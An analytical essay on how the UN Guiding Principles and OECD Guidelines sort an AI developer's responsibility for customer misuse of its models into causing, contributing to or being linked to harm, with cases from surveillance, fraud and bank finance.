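# Cause, contribute or linked: AI developers' human rights responsibility for misuse by customers

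## The three categories, who applies them, and how AI models reach customers

International standards on business and human rights sort a company's involvement in harm into three categories: the company may cause the harm, contribute to it, or have products that are directly linked to it through a customer, supplier or other business partner. The category determines what the company owes the people harmed. The scheme dates from 2011 and covers every industry. For developers, the companies that build AI models and supply them to others, the hard cases mostly involve customers, who can use a general-purpose model in ways the developer never intended or has expressly forbidden.

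One such case became public in September 2026. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a consultant working for Mali's national security authorities had used Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, to build a system that collects mobile phone data. The information came from Anthropic itself, whose *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. The company says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It also accepts "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services".

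Disclosure of that kind helps other developers and the public. But suppose a security service uses such a system to trace a journalist's sources. The journalist clearly has a grievance against the state, and probably one against the consultant. Does the developer also owe the journalist something, such as compensation, an apology, or at least some pressure on the people doing the spying?

### The two standards

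John Ruggie developed the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* as the Secretary-General's special representative on the subject, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. They apply to all states and to businesses of every size and sector. They create no new obligations in international law, and a company that falls short of them has not necessarily broken any law.

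Three of the principles matter most here. Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing human rights and address any adverse impact they are involved in. An adverse impact is an act that removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy a right. This responsibility exists whether or not the local government respects rights, and it goes beyond complying with national law. A developer therefore could not answer the journalist just by pointing out that the surveillance was legal where it happened.

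Principle 13 sets out the three categories. Companies should avoid causing or contributing to adverse impacts through their own activities, and should try to prevent or mitigate impacts directly linked to their operations, products or services through a business relationship. "Activities" include omissions, so a missing safeguard can count. Principle 17 calls for human rights due diligence, a continuing process of assessing impacts, acting on the findings, tracking the results and reporting on them. A company with too many relationships to examine one by one, such as a developer with millions of users, should begin where the risk of harm is greatest.

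The second standard is the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct, first issued in 1976 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy states. OECD (2023) is the latest revision. The Guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies and can't be enforced in court, but the governments have made a binding commitment to further their effectiveness. Fifty-one governments had signed up by June 2023: all the OECD's members and thirteen others, including Brazil and Ukraine. Mali is not one of them, but the Guidelines can still apply to the Malian case because adhering governments ask companies based in their territory to observe them wherever they operate.

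The two standards use the same three categories, and the OECD treats them as aligned. The OECD Guidelines cover more subjects, including bribery, tax and the environment as well as human rights, and they have a complaints procedure, which the UN Guiding Principles lack. The 2023 revision of the Guidelines put more emphasis on the downstream side of business, meaning how products are sold and used. It added due diligence on the sale and licensing of technology, and companies should now take account of "reasonably foreseeable improper use or misuse" of what they sell.

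Both organisations have since tried to apply the standards to AI. The UN human rights office launched the B-Tech project in 2019 to apply the Guiding Principles to technology companies, and one of the project's workstreams deals with generative AI, as UN Today describes. In 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which is voluntary, like the Guidelines it builds on. It divides the industry into suppliers of inputs such as data and computing power, companies that build and run AI systems, and companies that use them. Developers are in the second group, though many belong to more than one.

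### Cause, contribute, directly linked

A company causes an adverse impact when its own acts or omissions are enough to produce the harm. The OECD's AI guidance gives the example of an imaginary Company V, which trains a generative model on its users' private data without properly telling them and then fails to stop the model from leaking that data in its answers. This harm can occur without any customer doing anything wrong. Misuse seldom falls under "cause" because, almost by definition, someone else decides to spy, defraud or harass.

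A company contributes to a harm when it produces the harm together with others, or when it substantially facilitates or incentivises harm by another party. In the OECD's example, Company X sells an AI system that monitors workers by reading internal messages and flagging staff who often criticise their employer. One buyer with a record of unlawful union-busting uses the results to dismiss workers it believes are organising a union. In the OECD's view, Company X contributed to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to do harm, its design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the buyer's history made the outcome more likely.

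Harm is directly linked to a company when the company has neither caused nor contributed to it, but a business relationship connects the harm to the company's operations, products or services. The OECD's example comes from the supply side. A firm developing a cancer-detection system buys images from a contractor whose workers suffer psychologically from labelling them. A variation on the Company X example is closer to misuse. A university obtains the same monitoring system for a study of productivity, then secretly uses it on its own employees. The OECD concludes that Company X did not substantially facilitate this harm, because the reported purpose was harmless and the customer gave no cause for alarm. The OECD does not name the category, but by the definitions the harm is directly linked, since Company X has a business relationship with the university, the harm came through its product,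 and it neither caused nor contributed to the harm.

So when a customer misuses a model, the dispute will nearly always be over whether the developer contributed to the harm or was only linked to it. Ruggie (2016) wrote of the three situations that "a different responsibility is attached to each". Broadly, a company that contributed should help to remedy the harm. A company that was only linked need not provide a remedy itself, but should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the conduct of the party doing the harm. The journalist's claim on the developer could depend entirely on this distinction.

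### Who hears a complaint

Every government that adheres to the OECD Guidelines must set up a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints that companies have not followed them. Depending on the government, the NCP may be a senior official, a committee of ministries, a panel with seats for business and trade unions, or a group of independent experts. Any individual or organisation can bring a complaint, which the OECD calls a "specific instance", to the NCP of a country where the company operates or is based. Since Mali has no NCP, a complaint about the consultant's system would most naturally go to the American one.

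If several countries have an interest, their NCPs first agree on which of them will lead, ideally within two months. The lead NCP then has about three months to make an initial assessment. It considers who is complaining and why, whether credible information supports the complaint, whether the company's activities seem linked to the problem, and whether taking the case would serve the Guidelines. Accepting a case does not mean the NCP has found against the company.

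The NCP then offers its "good offices", usually mediation, which goes ahead only if both sides agree. It publishes a final statement whether or not they settle, normally within three months of the end of the proceedings. If talks have failed or the company has refused to take part, the statement sets out the issues and each side's position, and should include recommendations where relevant. Finally, the NCP follows up on the agreement or the recommendations. The procedure should take about a year.

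An NCP cannot fine anyone or order compensation. It can choose whether to state that a company observed the Guidelines, though some countries' laws or case rules may not allow such a statement. A complaint can therefore end without anyone deciding whether the company contributed to the harm. There is also no appeal body to make NCPs' decisions consistent. The OECD's Investment Committee can clarify what the Guidelines mean, but may not draw conclusions about an individual company.

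The offices also vary in quality. The OECD's *2023 Annual Report on NCP Activity* reports that four NCPs had done no promotional work and had received no complaint in five years. The 2023 revision offered governments ideas for strengthening their NCPs, but *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines Sets Stronger Standards for Companies* points out that the revision largely did not require specific improvements.

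### How a model reaches its user

How a model reached the person misusing it heavily affects what its developer could have known and done about the misuse. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) describes a chain that runs from data suppliers to model developers, then to "downstream developers" who build products on the models, the organisations that deploy those products, and individual users. BSR is a consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so its account of what developers can reasonably manage deserves some caution. Still, it is hard to dispute its basic observation that those nearest to the use are best placed to spot the harm but often lack the skills or money to do anything about it.

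The consumer app is the shortest route to the customer. The user has an account with the developer and types into the developer's own product, so the developer can in principle examine the account and the conversations, and it can act on them directly. When OpenAI found fraudsters in the Cambodian town of Poipet using ChatGPT for romance scams, fake investments and bogus police calls, it banned the accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

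The categories fit this simple route badly. Under the OECD Guidelines, an individual consumer acting for private purposes does not generally count as a business relationship, although a company can still contribute to harm that the consumer causes. So when a private person misuses an app, "directly linked" generally does not apply, and the developer has either contributed to the harm or has no involvement that the Guidelines recognise. BSR, however, includes users among a company's business relationships. The Malian consultant acted for a government, so would probably count as a business relationship on either reading.

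An API customer reaches the model through the developer's programming interface, often from inside its own product. The requests still pass through servers that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can see which customer sent them and, subject to its privacy terms, what they contained. It may not see who the end user is or what happens to the output. The developer can ask for know-your-customer information before granting access, cap the volume of output, filter it, restrict certain features or close the account. However, closing a large API customer's account also cuts off every innocent user of that customer's product.

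When a developer sells access to its model through a cloud reseller, the reseller hosts the model and holds the customer's account, so how much the developer learns about that customer depends on its agreement with the reseller. The OECD advises writing responsible-conduct requirements into contracts with sales partners and setting up a way for them to report risks. This is sensible, but the developer still relies on the reseller to watch for misuse. To stop an abusive customer, the developer may have to ask the reseller to act.

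Something similar happens when a contractor builds the model into a larger system and delivers it to a client such as a police force. The developer knows the contractor but may know nothing about the police. The police still fall within the standards, because business relationships extend beyond a company's direct contracts. In practice, the developer may see the contractor's traffic without being able to tell which client it serves. The Mali case is roughly similar, with one consultant between the model and the security authorities.

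In a custom government deployment, the developer knows its customer and may have adapted the model to the customer's needs. The contract and the system's design determine whether the developer can see how the model is used. If the government runs the model on its own closed network, the developer may never see the usage records. The OECD suggests that a seller can keep some control over a product after the sale by restricting services the product relies on, such as updates, customer support or server operation. This would affect a government with its own servers and a working copy of the model less than it would affect an ordinary API customer.

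Developers have the least control over models released as downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own suitable hardware. The developer cannot see or stop that use. It can attach a licence that forbids abuse, but the OECD concedes that enforcing one is potentially difficult for fully downloadable systems. BSR likewise finds that developers of open models have even less ability to track downstream uses or add safeguards after release. The developer therefore has to take almost all of its precautions before publishing the weights, for instance by testing the model or releasing it in stages.

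However a model reaches a customer, cutting off access has limited effect. Software the model has already written keeps running after the developer closes the account, and a database of phone records remains intact.

### Three questions for the categories

Developers can use the three categories to work out what they owe only if, among other things, informed people looking at the same facts would choose the same category, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. In 2017, six years after the UN endorsed the scheme, Debevoise and Enodo's discussion draft *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* was still proposing "concrete and practical" meanings for the three terms. The OECD's scenarios look easy to classify partly because they stipulate everything that matters, from the customer's record to the purpose of the sale.

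If a developer that contributed to the misuse and a developer only linked to it would both have to stop it, improve their safeguards and press the customer to change, the choice of category would affect little besides remedy. Remedy may be all that matters to the journalist, but the category may hardly matter to a developer deciding whether to take on a customer.

People outside the company may be unable to obtain the facts needed for classification, such as what the developer knew about the customer, which warnings it received, and how quickly it acted. Much of this information, if it exists at all, is in the developer's own records, and the NCP procedure is voluntary, with no power to demand them. Even what the developer shares with a complainant during the proceedings generally stays confidential unless the developer agrees to its release. The public knows about the consultant in Mali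 because Anthropic decided to publish.

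## How contributing to harm is told apart from being linked to it

The UN Guiding Principles use the word "contribute" but give no test for it. Companies now use tests from later texts, the most influential of which grew out of a dispute about banks. Banks are in much the same position as AI developers because both sell products with many legitimate uses, and when a customer uses one to do harm, both can truthfully say that the customer made the decision.

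### The quarrel with the banks

In January 2017 the Thun Group of Banks, whose members included Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS, published *Implications of UNGPs 13b and 17*, a paper on what the Guiding Principles mean for corporate and investment banking. The banks argued that they generally cause or contribute to harm only through their own activities, such as how they employ people. If a client did harm with borrowed money, the bank would normally only be linked to that harm. The banks also introduced the idea of "proximity" to harm. A loan for a specific project was more likely to put the bank close to the harm than a general corporate loan, so the project loan called for more due diligence.

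An AI developer could make almost the same argument. It would make the developer responsible for how it trains its models and customers responsible for what they do with them, and the question of remedy would almost never come up.

In *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, Ruggie (2017) replied that the argument had no basis in the Guiding Principles. A company can contribute to harm that its client commits, and there is a continuum between contribution and linkage. A case's place on it depends on how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, how far it could or should have known about the harm, and how good its efforts to reduce the harm were. The banks skipped these questions by ruling out contribution from the start.

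Ruggie's example was a general corporate loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses. Under the banks' scheme, such a loan has low proximity because the money isn't tied to any particular prison. Ruggie thought the bank should investigate very thoroughly and attach strict conditions if it went ahead. If it did neither and still made the loan, he considered it "squarely in 'contribution' territory", regardless of the type of loan. By the same reasoning, selling a model through an API instead of as a custom system does not by itself determine whether a developer contributes to harm or is only linked to it. The assessment should examine what the developer can find out and do, which is affected by how it sells the model.

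BankTrack's *Leading banks under fire for misrepresenting human rights responsibilities* (2017) lists other critics, including the UN's expert working group on business and human rights and more than 30 civil society organisations. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thun Group of Banks releases new Paper*, the banks agreed at their annual meeting in June 2017 to clarify some of their statements, and a new version of the paper followed in December. The banks do not seem to have changed their position much in June. *Steps forward and steps back on the road to access to remedy* recounts that the report of that meeting still described contribution as "rare when providing financial products & services".

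Ruggie also commented on the seven invented cases that the banks had used as illustrations. The banks classed the first three as linkage, but they could have been contribution, depending on the circumstances. Yet in all seven the imaginary bank behaved well by making a reasonable effort to gather information, pressing the client or turning down the deal. Ruggie wrote that the label seemed "largely disconnected from the action taken by the bank". This was a criticism of the paper, but it also suggests that a careful company may act much the same whichever category it thinks it is in.

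### What counts as contributing

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) addressed the dispute in June 2017 in written advice to BankTrack, which campaigns on bank finance. OHCHR rejected the banks' main argument, saying that a bank's "own activities" include its decisions about third parties, such as the decision to finance a client. It then set out factors for telling contribution from linkage, but warned that no exhaustive checklist was possible.

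OHCHR's advice concerns corporate and investment banks. ItLeaves consumer banking for separate discussion because that raises different considerations, so the advice fits a developer negotiating with a ministry better than one offering a chatbot to the public. The UN's B-Tech project later took up the same problem for technology companies. Its *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (OHCHR B-Tech, 2020) accepts that a company can contribute to harm that a third party does with its product. The company's relevant activities include designing, promoting, deploying, selling and licensing the product.

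**Incentivising or motivating.** A company that incentivises harm makes it more likely that someone else will commit it, and OHCHR treats this as contribution in every case. It requires a specific action or decision by the company, since merely having a client doesn't motivate the client to do anything. OHCHR's example is a bank that advises a client to cut costs on an infrastructure project even though the cuts make it much more likely that neighbouring communities will lose their livelihoods. For technology companies, B-Tech looks at design, promotion and marketing that encourage or perpetuate harmful behaviour. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), which restates the B-Tech factors for generative AI, gives the example of a consent process that makes it harder for users to make informed choices about their privacy. Pitching a model to a police force as a way of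 identifying protesters would also count.

**Facilitating or enabling.** Most disputes about misuse will be over this factor. A company facilitates harm when it adds to the conditions that let someone else do it. Taken literally, that covers nearly every supplier, but OHCHR narrows it considerably. A bank does not facilitate harm just by providing finance, because finance is a useful service and the potential for abuse depends on what the client decides. The bank may have facilitated harm if it knew or should have known that a client or project carried a human rights risk and did nothing to get the client to prevent or reduce it. If it knew of the risk and took reasonable steps, it is in principle linked to the harm rather than contributing to it.

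The office compares two construction risks. In one, a bank finances a project that clearly threatens to force people from their homes, and never raises the matter with its client. The bank may have contributed to any displacement that follows. In the other, a client breaks health and safety rules, despite agreed standards and its own policies. The bank has not contributed to any resulting harm, but once it learns of the breach, it should use whatever leverage it has.

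B-Tech's version, as BSR restates it, adds two actions a technology company might take. It might customise a product in a way that makes misuse more likely, or supply a component that turns out to be critical to the harmful use of an existing technology. The customisation point is straightforward and will matter for government contracts. The component point is harder to accept as it stands, because a language model could become critical to a surveillance system without its developer ever learning that the system exists. It makes more sense to count the supply of a critical component against a developer only if the developer knew, or should have known, where the component was going.

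One factor is **what the company knew or should have known** about the harm. Including what it should have known prevents a company from protecting itself by not looking. The OECD's 2018 *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct*, which covers all industries, uses the wording "could or should have known" about the harm or the potential for it. "Could" is a demanding standard for a developer that processes its customers' requests on its own servers. It could discover a great deal about them by reading everything they type, but that would clearly invade their privacy. "Should" is the better guide, because it leaves room to ask how much looking is reasonable.

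One of the OECD's examples shows that whether a harm was foreseeable may depend on what is commonly known in an industry. A private equity investor with a seat on the board of a steel plant votes against buying equipment to treat the plant's run-off, which then pollutes a community's drinking water. The investor may not have foreseen this, but the harm may still have been highly foreseeable if environmental managers in the steel industry commonly know that such plants need the equipment. Common knowledge about the misuse of AI is growing as developers publish accounts of how criminals or security services misused their models. Each account makes it harder for the developer's competitors to claim that they could not have foreseen similar misuse.

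**The quality of due diligence.** A company that doesn't look for risks will miss them and so fail to act on them. OHCHR adds that good policies count for little if staff ignore or sideline them. But it doesn't expect a bank with a huge number of clients to catch every problem. The bank has to concentrate on the most severe risks, and may learn of other problems only when an outsider complains. It has not necessarily fallen short if it can show that it took reasonable steps to identify and prevent harm, though it may need to change its priorities afterwards. Developers with millions of users will rely heavily on this allowance. BSR mentions failures that could count against them, such as having no policy against certain uses and choosing design features that foreseeably increase the risk of harm.

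The OECD's corresponding factor focuses less on effort and more on how far the company's activities "actually mitigated" the harm or reduced the risk of it. The two approaches could give different results for a developer with a strict usage policy that it hardly enforces. It can point to the policy as a step it took, but the policy will have done little to reduce the risk.

Under the OECD Guidelines, a contribution to harm must be "substantial", which excludes minor or trivial contributions. The OECD explains that having a business relationship with the wrongdoer, or creating general conditions in which harm is possible, is not necessarily enough, and that the activity should "substantially increase the risk". In its example, a retailer sets delivery deadlines it knows are unworkable and restricts the manufacturer's use of subcontractors, which pushes the manufacturer towards excessive overtime.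 The retailer may be contributing to the harm if it takes no steps to reduce that risk.

The Guiding Principles contain no such requirement. In a footnote, OHCHR plays down the difference, arguing that a trivial effect on a client does not make abuse happen or make it more likely, so it is not contribution anyway. This is true of trivial effects, but supplying a product that makes an abuse slightly more likely would seem to count as contribution under the UN's test and not under the OECD's.

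The gap matters for AI because customers can often get similar help elsewhere. Suppose a fraudster uses one company's model to write convincing messages in Japanese, and three other models would have done it equally well. The OECD's list of factors doesn't settle whether the first developer substantially increased the risk. If the existence of alternatives were an excuse, all four developers could use it, and none would count as contributing. That is hard to reconcile with a definition under which companies can contribute in combination with others. On the other hand, if the model saved the fraudster only a few minutes, its help hardly seems "substantial".

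### One surveillance tool, two buyers

The OECD's 2026 guidance on AI applies these ideas to Company X's system for monitoring workers. Company A, which bought the system and used it against a union, had reportedly been fined before for union-busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent.

The OECD finds that Company X contributed to the dismissals, and its reasoning starts with the product and then turns to the customer. In terms of the factors, the design facilitated the abuse, Company A's record made it foreseeable, and without safeguards, nothing reduced the risk. The OECD does not find that Company X facilitated the university's secret monitoring of its staff, because Company X had no particular reason to expect misuse.

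The two results are harder to reconcile than they first appear. The product is the same in both cases, presumably with the same lack of safeguards, yet the poor design that counted against Company X in the first case does not make it a contributor in the second. The OECD also judges intended use differently, by what the system is for in Company A's case and by what the buyer said it was for in the university's. A stricter judge might point out that universities are employers too, and that secretly monitoring staff is about the most predictable misuse of such a system. Company X could have guarded against this by, for example, restricting the system to volunteers in the study.

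The OECD does not discuss a third buyer, a firm with a clean record that wants the system for ordinary workplace monitoring. If that firm used the system to break up a union, Company X would probably still be contributing to the harm, since the harm would come from using the product as intended. The firm's clean record would weaken the case that Company X contributed, but the reasons based on the product's design would still apply.

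General-purpose models usually lack the feature that counted most against Company X, an intended use that is likely to do harm. A case about misuse will therefore depend mainly on the safeguards and on what the developer knew about the customer. A surveillance contractor that signs up as a marketing start-up resembles the university, while one that openly names a security service known for jailing journalists as its client resembles Company A. Customers who say very little about themselves fall between the two, and the result then depends on how much the developer should have asked.

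### How doing nothing can become contributing

The OECD's AI guidance labels only one worked example as linkage, and it concerns a supplier, the image-labelling contractor used by the cancer-detection firm Company Y. The OECD says linkage can also arise after a system is sold, often because of unmitigated design risks or high-risk end users, but it doesn't work through such a case. A report from the UN human rights office to the UN Human Rights Council gives examples involving customers, including an employer that uses social networking tools to intimidate staff and a state that uses technology for extrajudicial surveillance. The report uses these examples to show that due diligence must cover how customers use a product, but it doesn't classify them as cause, contribution or linkage. A developer looking for an official example of linkage through misuse therefore has to reason from the university's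 case or from banking.

OHCHR's banking advice is clear that linkage requires a connection between the harm and the product or service itself, not just a business relationship. If an API customer underpays its cleaners, the developer is not linked to that harm merely because the customer's website has a chatbot built on the developer's model. But there is a link if the customer uses the model to choose which cleaners to dismiss for joining a union.

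Linkage can turn into contribution if the company does nothing. In the OECD's example, if Company Y keeps buying from the labelling firm without taking any steps to reduce the harm, its link "may evolve into a contribution" over time. OHCHR says much the same about a bank that learns of an abuse by its client. If the bank takes no reasonable steps in response, it could eventually be facilitating the continuation of the abuse. Such steps might include raising the matter with the client's board, persuading other lenders to join in, or making further finance depend on correcting the problem.

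The change occurs because each renewal, delivery or month of service is a fresh decision by the company, which it now makes knowing what the customer is doing. This suggests that a company whose inaction facilitates the *continuation* of abuse has contributed to what happened after it should have acted, but not necessarily to what came before. Suppose a security service uses a model to trace a journalist's sources in March, the developer learns of it in April, and the service traces another journalist's sources in June because the developer left the account open. The second journalist has a much stronger claim than the first that the developer contributed.

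Neither the OECD nor the UN office says how long "over time" is. Banks and manufacturers may need months to change a client's or supplier's behaviour, and ending the relationship suddenly can hurt the people they are trying to protect. A developer that hosts its own model can suspend an account within minutes, so there seems to be little reason to give it months. It may still need time to confirm that the misuse is real, especially if many innocent people rely on the customer's product.

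In *Business Model Red Flags* (2026), Shift, a non-profit organisation that advises on the Guiding Principles, distinguishes sales to a known commercial customer from sales to the general public. A company selling to a known customer starts out as potentially linked to harm, and may be contributing to it if the company knows of the harmful use, or the risk of it, and does nothing. Shift's example, taken from the UN Global Compact, is a company that sets up a shell company to conceal its sales of surveillance technology to repressive governments. The company may be contributing to the harm if it knew or should have known that the governments were likely to use the technology to violate people's rights.

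Shift says a company that sells to the public could be contributing to the harm consumers do to others if it is or should be aware that a minority will misuse its product, and it fails to adapt the product or otherwise reduce the risk. No individual customer needs to have raised suspicion. The test can therefore be applied to consumer apps, whose developers cannot know millions of users personally but can know that some of them will try to produce fake nude images of classmates. Shift's examples of steps to reduce the risk include terms of use and warnings on packaging. These may be adequate for a power tool, but they look like a bare minimum for an AI model, because its developer can also block requests and watch for patterns of abuse.

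### BSR's flowchart and the jailbroken chatbot

BSR, a consultancy, has turned the test into a flowchart for people who work on responsible AI. The flowchart is an attempt to reduce the UN and OECD texts to yes-or-no questions, but it doesn't replace them. BSR had already tried something similar for companies in general in *Seven Questions to Help Determine When a Company Should Remedy Human Rights* (2021).

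The flowchart has four questions:

1. Will the company's own acts or omissions be sufficient to produce the harm? If so, it causes the harm.
2. Will its activities, relationships, products or services be involved at all? If not, it isn't linked to the harm.
3. Will its products, services or relationships facilitate, enable, incentivise or motivate someone else to cause the harm? If so, it contributes.
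4. Are its due diligence efforts, including its efforts to prevent or reduce the harm, of sufficient quality? If not, it contributes.

A company is directly linked only if it is involved in the harm, does not facilitate or incentivise it, and has done good enough due diligence.

BSR's test is clearer than the texts it draws on, but also stricter in two ways. First, it defines facilitating as adding to the conditions that make it possible for a third party to cause harm, without the OECD's requirement that a contribution be substantial. Second, its flowchart treats a company as contributing whenever its due diligence is poor, even if better due diligence would have made no difference. If a developer has no real safeguards and a fraudster uses its model to correct the spelling in one letter, the developer deserves criticism. But it hardly increased the risk to the victim, and under the OECD's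 test it probably did not contribute to the harm.

BSR's own example shows the problem with the wide definition of facilitating. A developer offers a general-purpose chatbot with robust safety protections, and bad actors jailbreak it (get around the protections) and use it to create disinformation campaigns. BSR says the developer is linked to the harm. But the chatbot clearly added to the conditions that made the campaigns possible, so a literal reading of the flowchart would make the developer a contributor. BSR's conclusion makes more sense on OHCHR's narrower view, in which a useful service does not facilitate harm by itself and a company that takes reasonable steps remains linked to the harm rather than contributing to it. BSR describes the flowchart as illustrative and not fully determinative, and this example is a good reason to treat it that way.

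The verdict also depends on BSR's assumption that the protections are "robust", but chatbots vary greatly in how much effort it takes to get around them. If a widely shared prompt defeats the protections and the developer leaves the prompt working for months, the developer knows of the risk and is not acting on it, which by Shift's reasoning could make it a contributor. This is consistent with BSR's verdict, which applies to developers that have done the work of preventing misuse.

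Who runs the campaign may also matter. The developer could be linked to the harm if a public relations firm with a paid account ran it, but under the OECD Guidelines generally not if a lone hobbyist did.

### Is the boundary too vague?

OHCHR concedes that the line between contributing to harm and being linked to it may be difficult to draw precisely in practice, and BSR calls it blurred. The legal scholar Tara Van Ho makes this criticism at length in *Defining the Relationships* (2021). She observes that the terms "cause", "contribute" and "linked" determine when a victim is entitled to seek remediation from a business, yet scholars had largely ignored them. She finds "confusion and uncertainty" about what they mean. She proposes a new system for interpreting the terms that builds on existing authoritative guidance, rather than recommending that they be abandoned.

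The objection is strongest if involvement in harm comes in degrees, because it then seems arbitrary that the responsibility to provide remedy begins at one point on the scale, especially when nobody can say exactly where that point is. Two developers whose conduct differs only slightly could fall on opposite sides of it, so that only one of them would owe the victims remedy.

Debevoise and Enodo tried to write sharper definitions in their 2017 draft. In *John Ruggie clarifies key terms of UN Guiding Principles* (2017), Ruggie welcomed more detailed guidance for particular industries but rejected new language that was inconsistent with the original texts. For example, he objected to the draft's use of conduct that "materially increases" the risk of harm as a test of causing it, and to its use of company "benefits" in deciding linkage. He had the same complaint about the banks' use of "proximity".

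His concern is understandable, because the banks had introduced their new term alongside a theory under which they would almost never contribute to harm. Still, the following year the OECD itself wrote that an activity should "substantially increase the risk" of harm before it counts as contributing. That wording is similar to "materially increases", which Debevoise and Enodo applied to causing harm. Official guidance has also had to add terms, so the dispute is over which additions are faithful to the scheme.

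A more practical reply is that people do use the test. BankTrack, a campaign group, has applied the UN office's factors to eight cases in which it argues that banks contributed or may have contributed to abuses. Its findings are no more neutral than the banks' view that contribution is rare, and the two sides still disagreed despite having the same advice. The exercise shows that the factors give people specific questions to argue about, such as what a bank knew before it signed, but not that they will agree on the answers.

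OHCHR expects such disagreements over contribution and linkage, and says they should go to dialogue with those affected or to a legitimate grievance process. Many vague legal standards become clearer as disputes are decided. "Reasonable care" means little in the abstract, but after enough judgments a driver or a surgeon has a fair idea of what it requires. The weakness in OHCHR's answer is that clarifying a standard this way requires a body that decides cases, gives reasons and is reasonably consistent, and the complaints procedure described earlier does not guarantee any of these.

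For developers, the test is vaguest for cases between the two extremes. A developer that customises a model for a notorious secret police force is clearly contributing to harm if the force uses it for repression. One that screened its customer, built sensible protections and closed the account on learning of misuse is linked at most. But much misuse involves a developer with some safeguards, some warning signs and an API customer it knew little about. The test includes the right questions for these cases but doesn't specify how much weight each answer should have.

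### Is the test circular?

The other objection is that the test seems circular. The OECD writes in its AI guidance that the level of due diligence "will vary depending on the involvement" with the harm, but also that a company's involvement can change depending on how far its due diligence has reduced the risk. So a developer apparently can't tell how much due diligence it owes until it knows its category, which it can't know until it has done the due diligence.

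Ruggie's comments on the banks have the same problem, though only slightly. He wrote that the scope of due diligence should depend on the nature of the risk and on the bank's connection to it, as defined by the categories. But in his prison example, the severity of the alleged abuses was by itself reason enough to investigate thoroughly before anyone decided which category the bank was in.

According to OHCHR, the severity of the potential harm is the most important factor in determining the scale and complexity of due diligence. The size of the company and the nature of its business matter too. None of these factors depends on whether the developer would be contributing to the harm or linked to it. A developer considering a sale can therefore start by asking how badly the customer could hurt people with the model, and use the answer to work out how much checking and protection the sale needs.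 If harm follows, comparing what the developer did with what the risk called for helps to decide whether it contributed to the harm or was linked to it. That category then determines how the developer should respond.

On this reading, the OECD's sentence about the level of due diligence is just loosely worded. The text that follows it is about responses, such as stopping the harm, remedying it or using leverage. These can sensibly depend on the category because they come after the category is determined.

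OHCHR also says that contribution depends on a company's acts or omissions, not on whether harm occurred. If harm alone were enough, a bank would have contributed to every abuse connected with its products, however hard it had tried to prevent it. The office considers that an unreasonable standard. It would also remove an incentive for AI developers to invest in safeguards, since a company that spent heavily on them would be in the same category as one that spent nothing.

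The order of reasoning therefore isn't circular, but victims may find its consequence hard to accept. Two people could suffer the same harm from the same kind of misuse, and whether a developer owes them remedy would depend on how well it had done its checks, which they had no part in and may never see. The person whose abuser used the more careful developer's model would have the weaker claim. This can be defended as fair to the developer, which did what it reasonably could. But the victim then has to seek remedy from the customer who did the harm, and if that customer is a security service, it may provide none.

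## What each category requires a company to do

The person harmed through the more careful developer's model has the weaker claim because of Principle 22 of the UN Guiding Principles. Under it, companies that find they have caused or contributed to harm should provide remedy, or cooperate in providing it, through a legitimate process. Remedy means putting the harm right for those affected, for example by apologising, paying compensation or restoring what they lost. A company only linked to the harm may choose to help, but the principle does not require it to.

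Principle 19 deals with preventing and ending harm. BSR explains that the appropriate action depends on how the company is involved and how much leverage it has. A company with leverage should use it, and a company without enough should try to get more. The OECD's 2026 guidance on AI describes similar duties.

| Category | Stopping the harm | Remedy | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Stop the harm, or prevent it if it has not happened yet | Provide remedy | Seldom relevant, because the company's own conduct is enough to produce the harm |
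| Contribute | Stop or prevent its own contribution | Remedy its share of the harm | Use leverage, and build more if necessary, to reduce whatever risk remains |
| Directly linked | Get the other party to prevent or reduce the harm | No duty to provide remedy itself, but it should press the other party to do so | Use leverage, and build more if necessary |

For a developer that runs its own model, the last two rows, contributing and linked, differ mainly in remedy, which can be expensive. The same action, such as closing an account or repairing a safeguard, may be how the developer stops contributing to misuse or how it properly uses its leverage when it is only linked.

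Suppose a fraud ring uses a model to cheat 2,000 people out of $500 each. If the developer is only linked to the harm, it does not owe the victims any of that $1 million under the standards. It should press the fraudsters to repay them, which is unlikely to work. A developer that contributed to the harm should remedy its share, but neither standard has a formula for calculating it. The OECD says remedy should be proportionate to the significance and scale of the harm, which helps determine the total but not how to divide it between the fraudsters and the developer.

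The prospect of paying for harm encourages developers to take precautions, but it also discourages them from investigating closely afterwards. Principle 22 applies when a company finds that it caused or contributed to harm, so the company is usually the first to judge its own role. A thorough investigation might reveal that it ignored a warning and therefore contributed to the harm.

### Leverage before, during and after a sale

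A developer's leverage is greatest before it accepts a customer, because it can still refuse the sale. The OECD suggests screening customers with a system that flags high-risk sales without delaying the rest. The developer sets criteria, and staff investigate any sale that meets them before approving it. The criteria could come from the OECD's list of risk factors, which includes the type of product (such as surveillance or predictive policing), the type of user (such as an intelligence agency) and the place (such as a conflict zone). Staff would investigate a contractor for an intelligence agency, but not a bakery that wants a chatbot.

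The developer can combine this screening with its existing checks for export controls and sanctions. The OECD also recommends training staff to recognise risky uses and including responsible conduct in sales teams' performance incentives. These incentives are important because a salesperson paid only on revenue has little reason to raise concerns about a large contract. BSR advises examining the customer's overall operations as well as the proposed use, since a police force can restrict many rights whatever its stated use for the model.

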